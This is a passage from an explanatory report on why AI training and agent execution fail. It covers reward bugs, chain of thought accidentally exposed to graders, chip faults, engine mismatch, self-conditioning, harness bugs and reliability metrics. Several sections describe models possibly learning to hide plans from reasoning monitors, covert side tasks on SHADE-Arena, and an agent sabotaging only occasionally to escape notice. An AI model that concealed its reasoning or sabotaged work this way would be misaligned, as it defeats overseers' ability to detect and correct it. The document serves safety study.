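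The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they see a defect, so that any labeler could halt training. This makes the most sense for the team's "online" runs, in which labelers kept rating the model's latest output. They would have seen the problem at once, but they could only give low ratings, which the flipped sign turned into rewards.

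This is a very clear execution failure, because the objective and the method were fine and the same code without the bug would have produced a model that wrote cheerful text. Anyone who read a few lines of the output could also tell that something had gone badly wrong.

### When reward code could read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can search it for signs of trouble, such as a refund assistant's plan to approve a claim without checking the order. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning includes a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave the plan out and still cheat. Some developers therefore try to compute the reward without using the chain of thought.

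Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a practice task). The affected episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In describing the error, Anthropic did not explain what caused it or how staff found it.

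The exposure may have had little effect. In a comment under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one reader argued that there is no reason for the model's reasoning to affect code that checks whether an office task is complete. Another replied that a reward model would probably penalize a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports the reply, because in some cases preference models, which judge how good a response is, received the reasoning. The company says this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, but it does not know whether the effect was significant.

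Anthropic's tests do not settle whether the training error affected Mythos Preview. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable generally, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been trained with the same error. Anthropic had no copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error to compare it with.

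The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed to an earlier, separate error that had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. By the test in the first section, that lack of clarity was a design failure. Readers commented on the post that the problem continued in Opus 4.7, at 7.8% of episodes, and to a much smaller extent in Opus 4.8.

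OpenAI made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Some of its graders, language models that score other models' work, had access to those models' reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automated system to detect such exposure and scanned its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in its score for *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

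Redwood Research's reviewer found most of this reassuring, but described a kind of damage that OpenAI's published evidence could not rule out. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes, the model might learn to leave out such remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. The reviewer thought this unlikely (perhaps 3%), but noted that a commercial run may be so large that even 15 episodes per million exceed the training in most published experiments on the question.

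Neither company can remove the effects of the affected episodes from a finished model. Withdrawing the model might not solve the problem either, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. If a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successors may learn to do the same from text that looks normal.

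### Chips that miscalculate

Training can also go wrong when the code is correct. In *silent data corruption*, a defective chip returns a wrong result without an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large runs to hidden hardware defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long use, so a chip that passed its tests may later start to miscalculate.

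The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position in the number. Computers store a number as a fraction and an *exponent*, which sets its scale. In the 16-bit format bf16, an error in the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.504, which will hardly affect training. An error in the top bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The machines in a large run combine their calculations to update a single set of weights, so one bad chip can spoil the update for all of them.

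Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults cause brief, visible spikes in the *loss*, the measure of the model's error that training is meant to reduce, while others make the weights diverge permanently. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately inserted faults to see which calculations are most vulnerable. They found that when the model computes its output, lasting damage comes mainly from faults in the step that determines which earlier tokens it attends to. When the training software calculates how to change the weights, the size of the numbers involved matters much more than the location of the fault.

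*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that corruption can pull the weights away from their correct values while the loss stays about the same. This may be harmless, since different sets of weights can work equally well. But a developer who watches only the loss would not know it had happened, and would have no correct copy of the weights to compare with.

### One model in two engines

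Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and learning from them, and developers usually use different software for each. An *inference engine* such as vLLM generates the answers quickly. A *training engine* such as Megatron then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights. Both load the same weights and should compute the same probabilities, but in practice the results differ slightly, for much the same reasons that served answers vary at temperature zero. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that some inference engines also use lower-precision numbers to save time.

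*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap at each token as the logarithm of the training engine's probability minus the logarithm of the inference engine's, which is zero when they agree. The paper traced these gaps through one sentence of an answer to a competition mathematics problem, with identical Qwen3-8B weights in both engines. Small gaps can add up. If the training engine gave every token a probability 0.1% lower than the inference engine did, its probability for a 1,000-token answer would be only 37% of the inference engine's. Real gaps go in both directions and partly cancel.

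The usual training method assumes that a model learns from its own answers. When the training engine and the engine that serves users don't match, it learns from the answers of a slightly different model. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), this biases the updates to the weights, and the weights that work best in the training engine may not work best in the other. In bad cases, training becomes unstable and the model's performance collapses.

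A common remedy, *importance sampling*, multiplies each token's influence on the update by the ratio of the two probabilities, and caps or discards extreme ratios. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio for one token does not correct for the difference in how likely the two engines were to reach that point in the text. Importance sampling also does not remove the difference between the engines once the model is in use.

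Other fixes are meant to make the engines agree. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* recommends replacing bf16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, in both engines. FP16 rounds eight times as finely but covers a much narrower range of sizes. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a fix for models that send each token to a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. The software records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. In October 2026, *Where Rounding Happens Matters* proposed making both engines round at the same points in the calculation.

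As with the variation in served answers, a mismatch between engines is a design choice if the team knowingly accepts it, and an operational fault if a setting has caused it while the team believes the engines agree.

### Checking a run before it ends

A graph of the reward would not have shown the flipped sign, because the model was getting steadily better at earning the reversed reward. Someone with the authority to stop the run had to read the output, or at least compare the reward with fresh human ratings.

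The reward code received Claude's reasoning by mistake, so reading the output would not have revealed the fault. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the reward code's input. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the inspection would still find a faulty episode 78% of the time, but at 0.01% it would find one only 1% of the time. To detect rare faults, a developer can use software to change only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed, as an outsider, that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

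The practical check for corrupted calculations is to repeat some of them. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step when they find one. Xia and colleagues recompute the most vulnerable calculations and monitor others, which lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76%, or about one to four days on a 60-day run. Both groups tested their methods on models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so the added training time and reliability at commercial scale are uncertain.

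The gap between engines takes the least extra work to monitor of these faults, because the training engine recomputes the probabilities anyway. A team can record the gap at every step and pause the run when it grows too large. But this check would have missed the fault that taught the 2019 model to write obscenities, because that fault was in the reward and did not affect the gap.

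## Why do agents make mistakes when carrying out a correct plan?

An agent can fail even when its training code, chips and servers work, because the model gets a single step wrong. For example, a refund agent might look up order 4417 instead of 4471. Such slips may be rare, but an agent has many chances to make one during a long task, and one slip can lead to others.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

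Most long tasks mix planning with execution, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning. Each model was given a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total that started at zero, and reported the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and each word determines the next step.

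The main test used open-weight models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion weights) and Google's Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

When the team tested looking up and adding separately, the models were nearly perfect at each, even over many turns. They did somewhat worse when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and worst when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

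Models that reason before they answer got much further in a different version of the test. The team put many words into one message and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of more than six words. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

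Sinha and colleagues were partly replying to an earlier claim that reasoning models only appear to reason, because they fail on long versions of simple puzzles. They objected that the models follow the correct method for many steps before going wrong, so the models evidently know the method.

### How small error rates add up

A model's *horizon length* is the number of steps it can carry out before its chance of a flawless run falls below a set level, usually 50%. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. To find the horizon length for a success rate s, Sinha and colleagues set the two equal and take logarithms:

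p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a step accuracy of 99% and a success rate of 50%, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it gives about 693:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's horizon of 2,176 steps at 80% success would imply about one error per 10,000 steps.

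The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the task. The running-sum test contradicts the first assumption. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. By this measure, too, the models became less accurate as the run went on.

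The other assumption often fails on real tasks because agents can repair a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which agents did programming, computer-use and scientific tasks. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of success when errors lead to more errors, and underestimates it when agents recover.

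### Self-conditioning

A model's accuracy might fall during a run because the conversation gets longer. Its earlier mistakes might also cause new ones, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The history was about equally long in each version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted errors.

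Even when the history contained no errors, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted into the history. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Models with over 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a long correct history but still got worse as the share of errors rose.

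This likely happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a fairly probable continuation. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when they saw their own failed attempt, but no lower when they saw a similar amount of correct code from other tasks. The harm largely disappeared in the biggest model tested, which had 7 billion weights. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they repeated a mistake from earlier in the conversation more than 75% of the time. Some of these mistakes came from the user, so a model may also copy errors it did not make.

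Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models. At turn 100, these models were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than probable ones. Another is that the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they thought about each turn afresh. When the team read the reasoning, it found no references to earlier answers.

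Other remedies were less useful. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their total at every turn helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only for tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

Deleting old reasoning can also do harm, as the Claude Code bug of March 2026 showed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier results. It could keep track while its reasoning stayed in the context, but it usually failed when the reasoning was removed, even if the researchers moved the same words into its visible answers. The model may have learned in training to rely on its reasoning only when that reasoning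 appears in the usual place.

Sinha and colleagues contrast self-conditioning with the way people typically get better at a task with practice. They didn't test people, and a clerk who adds numbers all day can also make more mistakes as they tire. Still, the contrast points to a real difference, because a model's weights stay the same during a task. By turn 100, all it has gained from the earlier turns is their text, which helps only if most of it is right.

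### When cleaning up the history backfires

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested whether removing mistakes from an agent's history helps it avoid new ones. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each take over half-finished tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, in which another agent had already entered a wrong value. They measured how many of the next few entries each model got right, usually including the one that was already wrong.

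A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length without useful information. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. The score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. The models had seen the correct value in both versions, but only the note indicated that work remained.

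The running sum exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history corrects the sum. But if a refund agent has paid the wrong customer, deleting the payment from its history does not bring the money back.

### Splitting a task into single steps

Another way to keep old mistakes out of a model's context is to make a separate request for each step and show the model only the current state of the task. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examined this method on two puzzles, with the optimal strategy included in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, it swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by slides and jumps, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces of each colour.

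Models generally did better when they produced one step at a time than when they gave one long answer. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method, with a vote on each step, to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error. But a model that sees only the current state cannot tell that an earlier step was wrong, so it cannot go back and correct it.

Voting makes up for this only if the model usually gets each step right. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most about 8% of the time on any step. If three independent answers are each wrong 8% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. On a few hard steps in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and mostly made the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of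 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

On its hardest steps, o4-mini typically left out one red piece when it wrote down a long row of identical red pieces, although these steps did not require a clever move. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. The hard steps differed from model to model, which suggests that they depend more on each model's tendencies than on the difficulty of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, lets the model look a little way ahead. The software asks for the next step several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight steps in a row, sometimes starting one move back. The software discards predictions that contradict the move already made, and continues until one candidate for the next step is three votes ahead. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 13 pieces of each colour, while isolated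 steps failed beyond 11. It needed about 7 million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as isolated steps with voting. LEAD can still accept a wrong step when all the early replies agree on it, so the team had to raise the number of replies to 70 for the longest puzzles.

### Do the newest models still make these mistakes?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the running-sum test on the newest models. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested Qwen3-8B, one of the 2025 models, with thinking turned off. The model processed 400 short records one at a time and had to number them, among other simple tasks. It never lost count in 20 runs, probably because adding 1 is much easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number. But when Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count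 in all 20 runs.

Serval also made a single change to the count in the model's history, setting it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so this is not quite self-conditioning, but a user would still get a wrong count from then on.

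Long conversation histories can make models less accurate, even when the questions don't get harder. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which kept question difficulty from rising, three models had an accuracy of 10% to 14% after turn 20 when given the full history, and 82% to 86% when given a verified summary of the current state instead.

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) requires models to write code for 3D scenes in which each event mechanically triggers the next. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored only about a fifth as well with 13 stages as with a few. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness. The models must also plan how to build the scene, so the drop may come from planning as well as execution.

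In real agent runs, planning often goes wrong first. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes and found that invalid actions were the most common kind, but these mostly followed from an earlier error, and the mistakes that started a failure were mainly errors of reasoning and planning. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Self-conditioning could explain this, but so could an agent faithfully carrying out a bad plan. Distinguishing the two would require planting errors.

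Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that long tasks fail mainly because models choose whatever looks best at the next step. They tested this, mostly with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that required following several links in a database of facts. When they forced the first choice to be correct, a simple step-by-step strategy did as well as one that looked ahead. This is compatible with the running-sum result, because that test required no planning and Wang and colleagues' questions required little execution. Neither test shows whether planning or execution is the bigger weakness in agents that people use at work.

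Agents sometimes fail to follow their own good plans. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulated business, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out correct strategies but did not act on them, and went bankrupt in two of three runs. In *KellyBench* (2026), which has models bet through a sports season, one model noticed that its command was broken and decided to fix it, but kept sending the same command.

### Faults in the software around the model

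An agent can also take a wrong step because its harness is faulty. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes from 40 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They drew a sample of 385 faults and sorted them by hand into four groups:

| Group | Faults | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
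| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, skipped or repeated tasks, failure to stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misread input, badly stored records |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Malformed requests, missing permissions |
| Infrastructure | 155 | Incompatible software versions, suppressed errors |

The counts add up to 370, and the paper does not account for the other 15. Nearly all of these faults lie in the software around the model. Even in the group that sounds closest to the model's reasoning, 48 faults concerned the connection to the model, such as outdated request formats, and 38 concerned the code that schedules the agent's steps and determines when it is finished. In one project, a wrong setting made the software run a sequence several times and repeat its tool calls. A refund agent with this fault could pay a customer twice even though the model had requested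 only one payment.

Models may cause more agent failures than this sample suggests. It consists of faults that developers had reported and resolved in the projects' code, and a developer who sees a model misread an order number can do little to fix the error in that code. Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to review the taxonomy, and one replied that many failures in practice are answers that look correct but are logically wrong.

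A better harness can also prevent or repair a model's slips. The harness in *StateM* (2026) stored the state of a task outside the model and checked each move to the next phase. It raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from a reference score of 83.1% to 92.1%, eliminating more than half of the failures without changing the model's weights. Such gains make it hard to tell how much of an agent's reliability comes from the model rather than the harness, a problem that the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes as unsolved.

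### A slip or a lack of ability?

A refund agent that occasionally misreads a digit has made a slip. If its job includes reading handwritten receipts and it can't read them at all, its developers chose an unsuitable model, which is a design failure. To tell the two apart, a developer can check whether the model gets the same step right under easier conditions.

One such check is to test the step by itself. The models Sinha and colleagues tested could look up and add almost perfectly, so their errors in the running sum were slips. A developer can also give the model the plan and more time to reason. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), models received a sketch of the solution to a mathematics problem and had to complete it. Anthropic's Opus succeeded in 113 of 171 trials within one block of reasoning and in 153 within eight. So in at least 40 of the 58 trials where it failed within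 one block, it could carry out the plan but had not yet done so. GPT-5.5 had much less room to improve and went from 162 to 168.

Repeating a step many times shows whether an agent's errors vary or stay the same, which researchers measure as *error-incoherence*. Varied errors suggest slips, but a consistent error does not prove that the agent lacks the ability, because success can also depend on where the agent starts. On the hardest step of one Checkers Jumping puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

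An agent's slip, like the engineer's mistyped refund limit, can also point to a design failure in the larger system. Suppose the shop's developers know that their agent gets 99% of steps right, and they give it a 200-step task that fails if any step is wrong. The agent will finish without an error only about 13% of the time. The developers could have predicted that most runs would fail, and they need to shorten the task, add checks or choose a more reliable model.

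## Do more capable models make fewer execution errors?

If the shop replaces its refund agent with a more capable model, the new agent will probably get more claims right. But before letting it pay claims unsupervised, the shop should also find out how consistent its errors are and how much damage they do. Suppose three agents each mishandle 5% of claims, so they get the same score on an accuracy test. The first always fails on receipts in a foreign currency, so the shop can send those to staff. The second gets different claims wrong every day, so nobody knows which ones to check. The third is just as unpredictable, but its errors cost $4,000 each, while the others' cost a few dollars.

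Two papers from 2026 examine more than accuracy. Neither distinguishes slips from errors caused by bad plans or missing knowledge, so both are only indirect evidence about execution.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. *Variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model's answers never vary and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between runs.

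The paper mainly uses a logarithmic version of this formula but reports similar results with others. The version based on the *Brier score*, which adds up squared differences, is the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose the refund assistant can approve a claim, refuse it or refer it to staff, and the right answer is to approve. In ten runs on the same claim, it approves six times and refuses four times. Each answer becomes a list of three numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others:

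- The average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the right answer is (1, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.
- Each approval differs from the average by 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and each refusal by 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.
- The total error is 0.80, so error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6.

If the assistant refuses all ten times, variance is 0 and so is error-incoherence.

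When a model only ever gives one wrong answer, this version of error-incoherence equals the share of runs the model gets right. An assistant that refuses a valid claim once in 100 runs scores 0.99, although its errors are rare and identical. So a high score doesn't mean that a model fails in many different ways. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that when GPT and Claude models failed a task they could sometimes pass, all the failing runs got the same field wrong in the same way about 74% of the time. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in such findings.

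Hägele and colleagues compare bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal and variance to industrial accidents. But execution failures can also cause bias, so this distinction doesn't match the one between design and execution failures. If a faulty script swaps the labels on some training examples, for instance, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, which is pure bias. Slips can be consistent too, as when o4-mini kept leaving out a red piece in Checkers Jumping.

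### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study's team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question.

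When the team sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone could explain the rise. The team also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the rest, but about the same accuracy. In SWE-bench, the same was true of runs in which the model took more actions.

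*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the correlation between longer reasoning and inconsistency comes from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can make more of them look right. The correlation would still be real, but longer reasoning would not cause the inconsistency. One of the hot mess paper's own results supports this explanation: a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A developer who wants consistent answers should not respond to the correlation by cutting the time a model has to think.

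Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though the trend was noisy.

The team got a clearer result by training very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models ended up closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably, as one would expect if execution improves more slowly than the choice of goal. It is not yet known whether this pattern holds for models millions of times larger that have many goals at once.

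Variance is easier to reduce than bias if a developer can run the model several times on the same task. Averaging the answers from E runs divides variance by E and leaves bias unchanged, which the team confirmed with o4-mini on GPQA. In the refund example, averaging four runs would cut variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and total error from 0.80 to 0.44. This works only for a decision the agent has not yet carried out, because the shop can't average refunds it has already paid.

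### Does inconsistent failure rule out a consistent goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and will not serve any stable goal. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that a ratio cannot support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, but it could still have a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

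A commenter on the post adds that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best way to reach a goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves vary as much as possible while the goal stays the same. This matters for deception, because an agent that wants to sabotage its developer's work might do so in only one run in ten to avoid attention. Its error-incoherence would then be 0.9 by the Brier formula.

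Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. This argument fails for the saboteur that acts in one run in ten. He also argued that high variance would be good news, since any unintended goals the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. But this assumes that varied outcomes come from varied goals, which is the point in dispute.

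David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, made a better argument. A capable system with a wrong goal would normally choose whatever serves that goal best every time, unless it gained something by varying its choices, so varied failures are some evidence against such a goal. This seems right for science questions, where a model gains nothing by alternating between wrong answers. The argument is much weaker for an agent that knows someone is watching. Johnston himself thought a well-calibrated version of the paper's claim would describe the results as "extremely weak evidence" about far more capable systems.

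RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of its experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main comparisons found a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those two used the tiny imitation models, and the other was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. For actual language models the evidence is mixed, as RobertM said.

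In a reply to RobertM's post, a co-author of the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. He still defended the link between longer tasks and error-incoherence, which the revised post calls the team's most robust finding.

### Twelve measures of reliability

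Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. These researchers at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
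| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats or tools, relative to normal accuracy |
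| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
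| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The researchers score outcome consistency by running each task several times and finding the share of successful runs, p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times, and both succeed in half of their runs. The first always succeeds on five tasks and fails on the other five. Its tasks score either (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 or (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its average is 1. The second succeeds in five of its ten runs on every task, so each task scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0 and its average is 0.

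The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its developers can find out which five tasks not to give it. But the consistency score doesn't distinguish between an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails, so consistency helps only when the answers are right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models five times on questions from a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring cut the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, and it could make some types of model repeat the same wrong answer.

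Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models dated from early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, to mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

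Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The dimensions differed a lot:

- **Consistency** improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
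- **Robustness** to tool failures and changed formats was already close to the maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the latest models generally coped somewhat better.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better. Their ability to tell which particular tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse.
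- **Safety** improved markedly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

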